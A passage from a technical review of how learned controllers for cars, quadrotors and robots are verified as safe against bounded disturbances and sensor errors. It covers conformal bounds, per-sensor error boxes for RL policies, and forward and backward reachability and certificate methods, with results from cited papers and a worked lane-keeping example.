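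Badings and Abate applied this to a simple model of a car, with position, heading and speed as its state. The car had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas, with Gaussian noise disturbing its heading. They divided the states into 320,000 cells. When they knew the steering sensitivity and the drag coefficient exactly, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.996. When they knew only that each lay in [0.8, 0.9], it was 0.995, even though their model conservatively lets an adversary change both values at every step. Widening the intervals to [0.7, 1.0] made the finite model too conservative to yield a useful bound.

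They also ran 10,000 simulations with both values at 0.85, and every run succeeded. A failure rate of 0.5% would have produced about 50 failures, so the success probability at those values is probably higher than the bound of 0.995. The simulations provide no evidence about the rest of the interval, which only the computed bound covers.

### When only the mean and covariance are known

A tester working from measured errors may trust their mean and covariance (the spread in each direction and how the components vary together) but not the shape of their distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, Kishida (2025) builds a verification method on this assumption and compares it with two earlier methods by Fazlyab and colleagues that use the same kind of optimisation.

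The norm-bounded method assumes that the input lies in a bounded set and covers every point in that set. The chance-constrained method uses an ellipsoid that contains the input with at least a chosen probability p. Kishida's method uses the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes (the worst tenth for ε = 0.1). The worst-case CVaR is the highest CVaR over all distributions with the given mean and covariance.

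Kishida tested all three methods on a two-dimensional linear system with a very small neural network controller, to compute where the state could be one step later. For the norm-bounded method, the current state could be anywhere in the unit disc. For the other two, it had mean zero and a covariance that gave an average squared distance from the origin of ½. The chance-constrained method starts from a disc with squared radius 1/(2(1 − p)), and the CVaR method starts from one with squared radius 1/(2ε). If ε = 1 − p, the discs are identical, and the two methods compute the same region for the next state.

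The chance-constraint and CVaR discs coincide because the same distribution is the worst case for both. It puts probability ε on the rim of the disc and the rest at the centre. With the covariance fixed, that much probability cannot lie any farther out. For ε = 0.5 the disc is again the unit disc, but it no longer contains every possible state. The chance constraint allows up to half the probability to lie outside, at any distance. The CVaR condition also limits how far out it lies, because the squared distances in the worst half may average at most 1. Individual states can still lie well beyond the rim, and in Kishida's plots some samples from a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution fell outside the regions of both methods.

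If the two methods give the same region, the reason to prefer CVaR must be something else. Kishida points out that the confidence method handles only ellipsoids, while the CVaR method also handles sets with flat sides, such as the region where a classifier scores one label above all others.

Distributions with the same mean and covariance can give different test results, as an experiment with a classifier of handwritten digits shows. Kishida generated inputs from six families of distributions, all matched to the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6, and measured the margin by which the network's score for 6 exceeded its highest score for any other digit. The network classified every sample from the normal distribution correctly, so a tester who had fitted only that distribution to the images would have seen no errors. The margin averaged 4.28 over the worst fifth of those samples.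 With the t-distribution, the network misclassified 5.7% of samples, and the margin averaged −0.09 over the worst fifth.

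## How is the admissible set chosen, and what if it is wrong?

With gusts of strength up to 0.8, the car in the running example never leaves its lane. This guarantee depends on the real wind staying within 0.8, and analyzing the closed loop cannot establish that. The tester has to get the bound from another source, and may get it wrong.

A gust outside the admissible set voids the guarantee but doesn't always cause a failure. Suppose a single gust of 3 hits the car in the middle of its lane. The car moves to x = 3, which is inside [−4, 4], a robust invariant set for gusts up to 0.8. If all later gusts are admissible, the car stays in its lane. If the car had been at x = 2, the same gust would have pushed it to 4.6, outside the invariant set.

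A wider bound covers more weather, but fewer controllers pass. If a controller leaves a fraction a of the deviation at each step, gusts up to c can't push the car past 4 as long as c/(1 − a) ≤ 4. For c = 0.8, every controller with a ≤ 0.8 passes. For c = 2, only those with a ≤ 0.5 do. For c above 4, none does, because a single gust can push the car past 4 even when it starts in the middle of the lane.

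In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) describe this trade-off for robots that learn while they operate. In one experiment, a small quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path while improving its controller. The safety calculation allowed for unmodelled vertical accelerations of up to 2 m/s² in either direction, which the researchers considered ample. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, although its safety controller could handle every disturbance in the set.

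In another flight, the quadrotor also checked the disturbances it measured against the assumed bound. The safety controller took over whenever the estimated probability that the bound held locally fell below a threshold. The quadrotor then kept out of the fan's airflow for the rest of the flight.

### Physical limits and measured errors

Some bounds follow from the hardware. For example, a motor can't deliver more than its maximum torque, so a set with that limit contains every torque error the motor can produce. Wind and most sensor errors have no such obvious limit. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers usually choose a noise bound from data or by judgement, and that the guarantee holds only if the bound covers every value that occurs.

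A tester with data can instead estimate a bound and state how often it will hold. In conformal prediction, a common method, the tester scores each of a set of calibration runs, for example by its largest disturbance, and uses one of the highest scores as the bound. A new run will then stay within the bound with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, provided that it and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

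That 95% is an average over all the calibration data the tester might have collected. With 100 calibration runs, the method uses the 96th smallest score, and according to Huang and colleagues, the resulting bound has a 43.6% chance of covering less than 95% of future runs. They therefore use a stricter version that picks a higher score. With 59 runs, the largest score covers at least 95% of future runs with 95% confidence. It covers less than that only if all 59 runs come from the mildest 95%, which has probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how long they are, because each run contributes a single score.

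*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) compares a known disturbance limit with an estimated one for a robot arm. If the engineer knows a limit on how fast the disturbance can change, safety holds with certainty. If a conformal estimate replaces that limit, safety holds only with the chosen probability, provided that the measurements in a sliding time window are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a strong assumption for disturbances such as wind, because each measurement of a gust resembles the one before it.

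### Data from a different controller

A disturbance bound estimated from data applies to runs like the recorded ones. A different controller takes the system to other states, where the disturbances may be different. This matters most when the disturbance includes the engineer's modeling error, which can depend on the controller's action.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single number x that must not fall below 0. In the model, x changes at the rate u, the control action. The real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the wrong sign. The calibration controller always applies the same negative u, which makes x grow, and every calibration run is safe. From these runs the engineer computes a bound r on the model error, then designs a new controller to withstand errors up to r. At x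 = 0, the new controller applies an action of at least r, which would keep x from falling even if the model were off by r. In reality x falls at a rate of at least r and leaves the safe region. The model error at that point is 2u, at least twice the bound.

A tester can avoid this problem by recording the calibration runs with the controller under test, since that controller is already fixed. But the controller must then run in the real world before it has been tested. Huang and colleagues reduce the dependence on the controller by calibrating on the error of a model's predictions instead of on the states. In their experiments, these sets kept an average coverage above 99% when the controller and the starting states changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

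### Sets that change with the state

A single disturbance bound for all states has to be wide enough for the worst state. Fisac and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian process to the measured disturbances. This statistical model estimates the disturbance at each state with a margin of uncertainty, and they use its 95% interval as the admissible set for that state. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) estimates the set in a similar way and updates the safe region whenever the estimate changes.

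Fisac and colleagues began a quadrotor flight with a disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s² everywhere, then replaced it with a learned set after ten seconds of data. This first learned set was too narrow. The vehicle soon measured disturbances close to the set's edge, and the safety controller intervened several times to keep the vehicle away from the ground. A second set, learned from twenty seconds of data, gave a safe region between those of the initial bound and the first learned set in size, and these interventions stopped.

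The 95% applies to each state separately. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the probability that all 20 lay inside their intervals would be 36%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the true probability is probably higher, but Fisac and colleagues note that current numerical methods can compute such joint probabilities efficiently for only about 25 points.

### One bound for every sensor

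Many tests of learned controllers use an L∞-norm set, which applies the same bound to the disturbance in every component of the observation. If s is the true state and ŝ is what the controller observes, the admissible set contains every ŝ with |s_i − ŝ_i| ≤ ε for all i.

Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, show that using the same error bound for all components can fit them badly. They trained a controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the widely used algorithm PPO, and added a constant error to one of its eleven observed quantities at a time. Without error, the total reward averaged 3,547.9 over 20 episodes. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity reduced it to 414.6, while the same error in the torso's angle left it at 3,583.8. The ranking also changed with the size of the error. At 0.2, the controller was most sensitive to an error in the torso's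 height, which reduced the reward to 2,169.2, compared with 3,395.5 for the angular velocity.

They propose a box whose width depends on both the component and the state:

B_r(s) = { ŝ : |s_i − ŝ_i| ≤ r_i(s) for every i }.

The tester does not supply the widths r_i(s). Instead, the tester chooses a tolerance β on lost performance, and the method looks for the largest box in which no adversary can cost the policy more than that. "Largest" means that the sum of the widths, averaged over the states the policy normally visits, is as large as possible. The constraint is

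J(π) − J(π_ν) ≤ β for every adversary ν that stays in the box,

where π_ν is the policy acting on observations altered by ν. J is the discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, with γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues call the result a Performance-Degradation Non-Uniform Uncertainty Set, or PD-NUUS.

### How the method finds the box

The loss can be written in terms of the advantage A(s, a), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average action in state s:

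J(π) − J(π_ν) = −E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

The average E is taken over the states and actions of the attacked policy. An attack may send the robot to states it would otherwise never visit, so we cannot compute this average from data on normal runs, and simulating every possible attack is infeasible.

Chen and colleagues therefore average over the states of normal runs and add a penalty for attacks that change the policy's behaviour a lot. The penalty is a weight α times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the attacked policy's action probabilities are from the normal ones. They then approximate the effect of an observation error by a quadratic function and replace its quadratic part with a larger one that treats each component separately. This leaves the constraint

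average over s of Σ_i [ ½ M_i(s) r_i(s)² + |g_i(s)| r_i(s) ] ≤ (1 − γ)β.

Here g_i(s) is the rate at which an error in component i changes the expected advantage, and M_i(s) combines the curvature with the penalty. If no width reaches its upper or lower limit, the solution is

r_i(s) = (κ − |g_i(s)|) / M_i(s),

with a single number κ for all states. The box is narrow wherever a small error has a large effect on the policy.

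The tester first runs the policy without an attack to estimate κ. At each step of the evaluation runs, the program computes the box around the true state, and an attacker picks an observation from that box. The policy acts on that observation, while the robot moves from its true state.

### How well the tolerance holds

Chen and colleagues tested four policies on three simulated robots. One policy was trained with plain PPO and the other three with methods meant to resist observation errors. Four attackers searched each box. One picked observations at random, one searched for observations with a low estimated value, one searched for those that most changed the policy's action probabilities, and one was a trained neural network. The four policies, three robots and four tolerances (5, 10, 20 and 40) gave 48 settings. The largest loss any attacker caused was within β in 37 settings and within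 1.25β in 41.

The tolerance predicts the loss much better than ε. On the HalfCheetah robot, with a uniform bound of ε = 0.2, the PPO policy lost 399.2 of its return of 421.5, while the policy trained with SA-PPO-SGLD lost only 11.6. With boxes for β = 40, they lost 34.2 and 22.4. The table gives the largest losses for all policies at β = 40. Five of the twelve losses exceed the tolerance, three of them by a factor of more than 2.5.

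| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO-SGLD | ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21.0 | 30.8 | 127.7 | 21.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 34.2 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 44.4 |
| Walker2d | 105.6 | 128.3 | 12.3 | 50.0 |

Even these figures may be too low, because a fifth attacker might find something worse in the same box.

The method depends heavily on the penalty. Without it, the PPO policy's loss on Hopper at β = 20 rose from 2.7 to 228.7. The tester has to tune the weight α for each policy and robot, and a small change in α can greatly change the loss. For WocaR-PPO on Hopper at β = 40, the trained attacker caused a loss of 189.0 with α = 0.15 and 21.7 with the chosen value of 0.2. For ATLA-PPO, the chosen value of 0.0075 gave the loss of 127.7 in the table, whereas 0.02 would have given 17.7. A poorly chosen α can also push many widths to their upper limit, where the formula for r_i(s) is no longer reliable.

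Chen and colleagues prove that the loss can exceed β by at most γ²G²/(2α(1 − γ)³), where G is the largest advantage in absolute value. This bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.15 and G as small as 1, it is over three million, while the returns in the experiments are a few hundred. The proof also leaves out the error from the quadratic approximation.

Discounting also hides failures late in a run. A reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value, so a robot that falls at that point loses almost no discounted return. On Hopper at β = 40, the trained attacker reduced the discounted return of SA-PPO-SGLD by 12%, but the undiscounted reward per episode fell by 63%, from 3,203.0 to 1,198.2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using average rewards instead.

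### A box fitted to the policy

Even if the calculation were exact, staying within β would not show that a policy is good, because the method fits the box to the policy. The same problem arises if a tester chooses the largest gust bound that keeps the car in its lane. That bound is 0.8 for the original controller, which leaves 0.8 of the deviation at each step, and 0.4 for a weaker controller that leaves 0.9. Both controllers pass on their own sets, but a steady wind of strength 1 pushes the car out of its lane under either one.

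Chen and colleagues argue that a robot is more sensitive to observation errors when it is about to fall, and their method is meant to narrow the box in such states. But a real gyroscope does not become more accurate then, and violent motion may well make it less accurate. A safety test with this box could therefore allow only small errors in the states where real errors do the most damage.

The box is still useful as a description of the policy, because it shows an engineer which sensors need to be accurate and in which situations. A safety claim also needs a second set, which describes the sensors' errors. If those errors lie inside the box in every state and the bound on the loss holds, the policy loses at most β in use. This rules out a failure only if every failure would involve a loss greater than β.

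### Learned sets for world models

Sometimes the engineer has no physical variable to bound. This can happen with a world model, a neural network that learns from camera images and actions to predict what will happen next. It represents the scene as a latent state, a long list of numbers without individual physical meanings. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, friction affects the result, but there may be no number in the latent state that represents friction.

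In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) treat the disturbance as a change to the model's prediction, which is a probability distribution over the next latent state given the current latent state and action. The adversary may replace this distribution with another if the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original stays within a set radius and the new distribution rarely produces states unlike the training data. The second limit is necessary because a model can give high probability to latent states that correspond to nothing physically possible. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction. They score each calibration run by the highest score among its steps, because the steps within a run are not exchangeable.

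The method was checked on a simulated car whose truly unsafe states could be computed. These are the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the car does. In one version of the test, the disturbance shifted the car's position. The table shows what happened when the admissible set was changed.

| Set | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
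| Calibrated | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Half the radius | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the radius | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| No limit on unfamiliar states | 75.9% | 0.0% |

A tester who doubled the calibrated radius would have rejected most of the safe states, and one who halved it would have missed more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. When a real robot arm served eggs from spatulas with different surfaces, a safety filter based on the calibrated set reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

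Seo and Bajcsy point out several limits. The coverage is an average over situations like those in the calibration data, and it may weaken as the adversary pushes the predictions away from those situations. Similarity to the training data is only a proxy for physical plausibility, and the adversary can't produce an outcome the model never learned to represent. They had 50 calibration runs for the robot arm, fewer than the 59 needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

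### The largest set a controller survives

A tester who does not trust any one bound can report the largest set for which the controller passes. For gusts of strength up to c, the car stays within 5c of the middle of the lane, so with the limit at 4, the controller passes for c up to 0.8, and 0.8 is its score. Like Chen and colleagues' box, this score describes the controller and not the weather, so anyone who wants to use the car on a particular road can compare the score with wind records from that road without repeating the analysis. Lin and colleagues' score for the taxiing aircraft already includes this comparison, because it is a share of the observed errors.

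With several disturbances, there is usually no single largest set. Suppose the car's sensor also has an error v of at most e, and the controller removes a fifth of the deviation it observes. The next state is then 0.8x + w − 0.2v, and the car stays in its lane if c + 0.2e ≤ 0.8. It can stay in its lane with gusts up to 0.8 and a perfect sensor, gusts up to 0.6 and sensor errors up to 1, or no wind and sensor errors up to 4. Maximising the sum c + e, as Chen and colleagues maximise the sum of their widths, would select the last of these, which is useless on a windy road. Measuring the sensor error in different units could change the answer. Reporting the whole trade-off between c and e is more informative.

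*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter changes, such as changes to a vehicle's mass or the strength of its steering response, under which the controller still meets its specification. Computing this set is intractable for a neural network controller in a black-box simulator, so the paper searches for the smallest change that causes a violation. An outer search proposes parameter changes, and an inner search looks for a run that violates the specification under each one.

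Such a search gives only an upper bound on the score, since it may miss a smaller harmful change. For a simulated car driving in a circle, an existing search tool found a violation at a distance of 0.143 from the normal parameters, on a normalised scale. The two-layer search found one at 0.102, and at 0.068 with an added heuristic. For a simulated lunar lander, the existing tool found no violation, but the two-layer search with the heuristic found one at 0.020. A tester using only the existing tool might have concluded that the lander's controller was more tolerant than the car's.

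A proof gives a bound from below, as the invariant set [−4, 4] does for the car's score of 0.8.

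## How is a controller checked against every disturbance in the set?

The car's reachable sets R(t) took one line of algebra. Those of a system with a neural network controller are usually harder to compute, even when the tester knows the network's weights, the dynamics f and the admissible set W(x). Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, for a common type of network, computing even the exact set of outputs over a set of inputs is NP-hard. Verification tools therefore compute over-approximations of the reachable sets.

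### Following a set of states forwards

Forward reachability analysis repeats the recursion for R(t) with sets that a computer can store easily. The simplest is a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. A zonotope has a centre c and a matrix G, and consists of the points

c + Gβ, with every β_i in [−1, 1].

Each column of G, called a generator, is a direction in which the set extends. If every generator points along an axis, the zonotope is a box. Applying a linear map to c and G gives the exact image of the zonotope, which is also a zonotope. Adding a box of disturbances appends columns to G.

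One time step of the analysis then goes as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible state at step t.
2. Compute a set that contains every action the network can output in those states.
3. Pass the states and actions through f and add the disturbances.
4. Enclose the result in a new box or zonotope, which is the starting set for step t + 1.

The car can serve as an example if we write its controller as a network. Let the next position be x + u + w, and let the network compute

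u = −0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x).

Neural networks commonly use the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Only h₁ is active for positive x and only h₂ for negative x, and u = −0.2x in both cases. This is the same controller as before, so we know what result to expect from the analysis.

With gusts up to 1, the car is somewhere in [−1, 1] after one step. Interval arithmetic computes separate limits for each quantity. Both h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.2, 0.2], which is its exact range. Adding the limits of x, u and w puts the next position in [−2.2, 2.2], but the true set R(2) is [−1.8, 1.8]. The whole error comes from ignoring how the action depends on the state. To reach 2.2, the car would have to be at x = 1 while the controller steered it 0.2 to the right, and the controller steers that far right only at x = −1.

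A zonotope keeps most of that link. Write x = β₁. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) always lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so h₁ = x/2 + 1/4 + β₂/4 for some β₂ in [−1, 1]. Similarly, h₂ = −x/2 + 1/4 + β₃/4. If β₄ stands for the gust, the next position is

0.8β₁ − 0.05β₂ + 0.05β₃ + β₄,

which is at most 1.9. The position and the steering now share β₁, so the correction counts against the deviation. What remains of the error comes from β₂ and β₃, which allow for the bends in the two ReLUs.

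Such errors build up because each step starts from the set computed in the previous one. The next table shows the computed right edge for gusts up to 0.8, which never push the car out of its lane.

| Step | True edge | Zonotope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.91 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 2.75 | 4.29 |
| 5 | 2.69 | 3.28 | 5.95 |
| 6 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 7.94 |
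| 7 | 3.16 | 4.17 | 10.33 |

The interval bound passes 4 at step 4 and the zonotope bound at step 7, but the controller may still be safe. Computed sets that miss the failure region prove the model safe up to that step, but sets that touch it may do so only because of the over-approximation, and the tester can't tell from the sets alone whether this is the case.

Interval arithmetic can rank controllers in the wrong order. A controller that removes half the deviation at each step would keep the car within 1.6 of the middle. But its actions cover a wider range, so its interval bound would grow faster than the one in the table.

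### Tightening the bounds

α,β-CROWN is among the most widely used tools for reducing these errors. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, it bounds a whole expression, such as x + π(x), at once by straight lines in the input. It starts from the output and works back through the network, replacing each ReLU with an upper and a lower line. If the ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and m > 0, the upper line joins the function's values at l and m. The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1.

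The tightness of the bound depends on α. For an upper bound on the car's position, α = 1 gives h₁ ≥ x, and the upper line for h₂ gives h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Then u ≤ 0.1 − 0.3x, so x + u ≤ 0.7x + 0.1 ≤ 0.8. Adding the gust raises the bound to 1.8, which is exact. With α = 1/2, the bound is 1.9, the same as for the zonotope. The verifier can search for good values of α automatically.

The other remedy is to split the input. If we cut [−1, 1] at zero, each ReLU is either always active or always inactive on each half. The network is then linear there, and the bound is exact again. Branch-and-bound, the procedure that α,β-CROWN uses, splits any box on which the bound is inconclusive and recomputes the bound on each piece. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. But the number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of state variables. For a quadrotor model with twelve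 state variables, halving the range of each one once produces 4,096 pieces.

The verifier typically begins with a quick search for a counterexample, using gradients of the condition to be proved. If it finds none, it computes bounds without splitting, and then starts branch-and-bound. The run ends with "verified", "falsified" or, if it reaches the time limit first, "unknown".

Even with perfect bounds on the network, the shape of the stored set is still a source of error. Suppose the state has two components and each step rotates it by 45 degrees, so eight steps return every state to where it started. If a tester encloses the set in an upright box after every step, the box's width grows by a factor of √2 each time, and after eight steps it is 16 times as wide as it should be. This growth is called the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it here because its generators rotate with the set.

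The tester can also bound several steps in a single calculation. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) treats the whole run as one expression, with the starting state and all the disturbances as its inputs. This avoids enclosing the state again at each step but takes more computation.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) keep linear expressions throughout, including at the handover between the controller and the dynamics. Earlier tools that combined the same two techniques often converted the set to intervals at that point, which loses the link between state and action. On a quadrotor model, an interval-based tool that they tested for comparison returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of trials. They report that splitting the starting set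 into eight parts reduced the computed volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the run time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

### Working backwards from a failure

The tester can also start from the failure region and ask which states lead there. Let B₀ be the failure region, and define

B_{k+1} = B_k ∪ { x : f(x, π(x), w) ∈ B_k for some w ∈ W(x) }.

Then B_k contains exactly the states from which some admissible disturbance sequence causes a failure within k steps. The controller is safe for k steps if no starting state lies in B_k. Yang and Ozay solve their one-player game with essentially this recursion.

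For the car with gusts up to 1, B₀ consists of the positions with |x| > 4. A gust can push the car out of its lane in one step if 0.8|x| + 1 > 4, so B₁ contains the positions with |x| > 3.75. The boundary of B_k is at |x| = 5 − 1.25^k. This value is 0.23 for k = 7 and negative for k = 8, so B₈ contains every position, including the middle of the lane. This agrees with the constant push, which takes eight steps to get the car out. With gusts up to 0.8, the condition for B₁ is 0.8|x| + 0.8 > 4, or |x| > 4, so the recursion adds no positions and the whole lane is safe forever.

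Working backwards can prove safety where a forward analysis fails. In an example from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), a robot drives towards an obstacle and passes above or below it, depending on where it started. A forward analysis that encloses both routes in one set also covers the space between them, including the obstacle. The backward sets, computed outward from the obstacle, do not overlap the starting region, which proves the robot is safe.

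Backward sets, however, are harder to compute than forward sets. A network maps states to actions, but the recursion needs all the states in which the resulting action leads into a given set. Without a neural network, the forward and backward computations differ only by a change of variables, as *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains, but a network's nonlinearities and the dimensions of its weight matrices prevent that conversion.

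An approximate backward set can support different conclusions depending on whether it contains the true set, B_k, or is contained in it. If a set that contains B_k includes no starting states, the controller is safe. If a set contained in B_k includes a starting state, a failure is certainly possible. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute both kinds. They also distinguish the states that may reach a region from those that must reach it, which differ when there are disturbances. To check that a controller avoids an unsafe region, we need the states that may reach it, since one bad disturbance is enough to cause a failure. To prove that it reaches a goal, we need states that must reach the goal whatever the disturbance, so the approximation has to be contained in the true set of such states.

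The algorithm combines forward and backward analysis. If the forward set at step 10 does not overlap the backward set for the remaining 10 steps, no failure can occur at step 20. Each analysis covers only half the run, so errors have fewer steps to build up.

### All the disturbances that cause a failure

The backward sets contain more information than a yes or a no. For a state x with k steps left, define

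D_k(x) = { w ∈ W(x) : f(x, π(x), w) ∈ B_{k−1} }.

D_k gives the set of all admissible disturbances after which a failure is still possible in the remaining steps. Like W, it is a set-valued mapping. The tester chooses W before the test, as an assumption about the world, while D_k is a result that depends on the controller, the failure region and the time left.

Any adversary that starts in B_k and chooses from these sets, with k falling by one at each step, causes a failure. Its first choice leads to a state in B_{k−1}, the next to one in B_{k−2}, and so on until the state enters the failure region. Conversely, every disturbance sequence that causes a failure within k steps consists of choices from these sets until the failure happens. The selections of D_k are therefore all the successful adversaries. Yang and Ozay construct a single failing run in this way and note that doing so takes little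 computation, since it needs only one state per step. Computing the sets takes nearly all the work.

The table gives D_k for the car with gusts up to 1.

| Position | Steps left | Gusts after which a failure is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | stronger than 0.23, in either direction |
| 3 | 5 | above 0.16 |
| 3 | 4 | above 0.65 |
| 3 | 3 | none |

A search for counterexamples might have returned only the constant push of 1. From that one sequence, an engineer could not tell whether the failure needs eight gusts of exactly full strength. The first row shows that the first gust can be much weaker. If the first is 0.24, the second has to be above 0.99, but if the first is 1, the second only has to be above 0.39. So the car leaves its lane by step 8 only if the wind is strong nearly all the time, though no gust needs an exact value.

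This also helps when an engineer repairs the controller. After retraining on one counterexample, the controller may withstand that sequence and still fail under a slightly different one. If D_k is empty for every starting state, no failing sequence is left. With several disturbances, the set also shows which combinations lead to failure. If a strong gust causes failure whatever the sensor error is, better sensors won't prevent it.

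The size of D_k is not a probability, because W only specifies which disturbances are admissible, not how likely they are. Errors in the backward sets also affect D_k. If the computed B_{k−1} is too large, D_k may include harmless disturbances. If it is too small, D_k contains only dangerous disturbances but may omit some.

### Certificates for unlimited time

Forward and backward recursions work one step at a time, and most have to stop after a finite number of steps. An invariance certificate covers unlimited time with a condition on a single step, so no error builds up. The α,β-CROWN tutorial's test with an energy-like function V, which gave the interval [−5, 5] for the car, is one such certificate. To certify a neural controller this way, the tester has to check the condition for every relevant state and disturbance.

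The verifier can search only boxes, while the condition concerns the states with V(x) ≤ ρ, which rarely form a box. The tutorial therefore rewrites it as a statement about every pair (x, w) in a surrounding box. For each pair, at least one of the following must hold:

- V(x) > ρ, so the state is outside the region that matters;
- ψ(w) > v, so the disturbance is not admissible;
- the next state x⁺ stays in the box and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

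Here ψ measures the size of the disturbance, and v is the limit on that size. If the verifier proves the statement and v/κ ≤ ρ, the state stays in the region forever. The simpler approach of requiring the third condition everywhere in the box often fails even when a valid certificate exists.

For the car with gusts up to 0.8, V = |x|, ψ(w) = |w|, κ = 0.2 and ρ = 4 satisfy all the conditions. If the tester had set κ = 0.3 instead, the verifier would have returned "falsified", because at x = 1 without wind the next position is 0.8 and the condition allows at most 0.7. This counterexample refutes only the certificate, because changing κ does not affect the controller's safety.

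*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) gives an early certificate for persistent disturbances. In its basic form, the method uses a network verifier to prove that the actions stay within a limit U as long as the observations stay within a limit Y. It then uses control theory to prove that the observations stay within Y as long as the actions stay within U and the disturbances stay within their bound. Neither limit can be broken first, so both hold forever. The method also works for networks with discontinuous outputs. On the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, its result was five times better than that of a traditional method, which uses only a bound on how strongly the network can amplify its input. Wang and colleagues also built an attack that found failures which extensive random simulation had missed.

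Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, add uncertainty about the model itself. Their certificate requires that one step from any state with V(x) ≤ ρ leads to another such state, for every admissible disturbance and every model error of a given class. They check this condition directly with α,β-CROWN. An older approach replaces the network's nonlinear parts with quadratic inequalities, which makes the problem easier to solve but the result more conservative. The new method certified regions up to 78 times larger than the older approach did. Tighter bounds may explain only part of that factor, since the new method also trains the controller and V to enlarge the region. A tester can leave out the controller's training by holding its weights fixed.

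### Hamilton–Jacobi analysis on a grid

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a continuous-time version of the dynamic programming that gave the car's worst-case margin. Let l(x) be the distance to the failure region, negative inside it, and let V(x, t) be the smallest value of l that any admissible disturbance can force between time t and the end of the run. The unsafe states at time t are those with V(x, t) ≤ 0. V equals l at the end of the run, and before that it satisfies

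min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, where H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d).

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, d is an outside disturbance and e is the error in the controller's estimate of the state. H is the fastest rate at which d and e can lower V by moving the state. A program solves the equation on a grid of states, working backwards from the end of the run.

Lin and colleagues adapted this method to controllers that act on uncertain estimates. The method normally also maximises over the control action, assuming that the controller knows the true state. With a fixed controller, there is no control action to maximise over, and the adversary chooses the estimation errors as well, so only the minimisation in H remains.

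The taxiing aircraft steers by a short formula, so the worst estimation error is always at one end of its range, and H is exact. Each solution on a grid of about a million points took at most two seconds on a graphics card, so Lin and colleagues could repeat the analysis for many settings of the steering formula. They found some settings that, unlike the original, remained safe at an error coverage of 0.997.

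The rover's controller is a neural network, so the minimum has no simple formula. At each grid point, α,β-CROWN computes bounds on the action over all admissible estimation errors, and the adversary may pick any action within those bounds. The result is conservative because some of those actions may never occur. But the true state is fixed at each grid point, so the analysis keeps much of the link between state and action that interval arithmetic loses. Computing the bounds took about 30 minutes on a grid of 100 million points, and solving the equation took 20 seconds. The unsafe region was larger than that of the conventional controller the network imitates. Imperfect imitation and loose bounds both contribute to the difference, and the analysis does not separate their effects.

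Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a popular tool that propagates sets, on a simpler rover problem. The network had two layers of 128 neurons, the position error was up to 0.5 metres in each direction, and the only obstacle was round, with a radius of 1 metre. The table gives the volume of states that each method could not show to be safe.

| Time horizon | Hamilton–Jacobi | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
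|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
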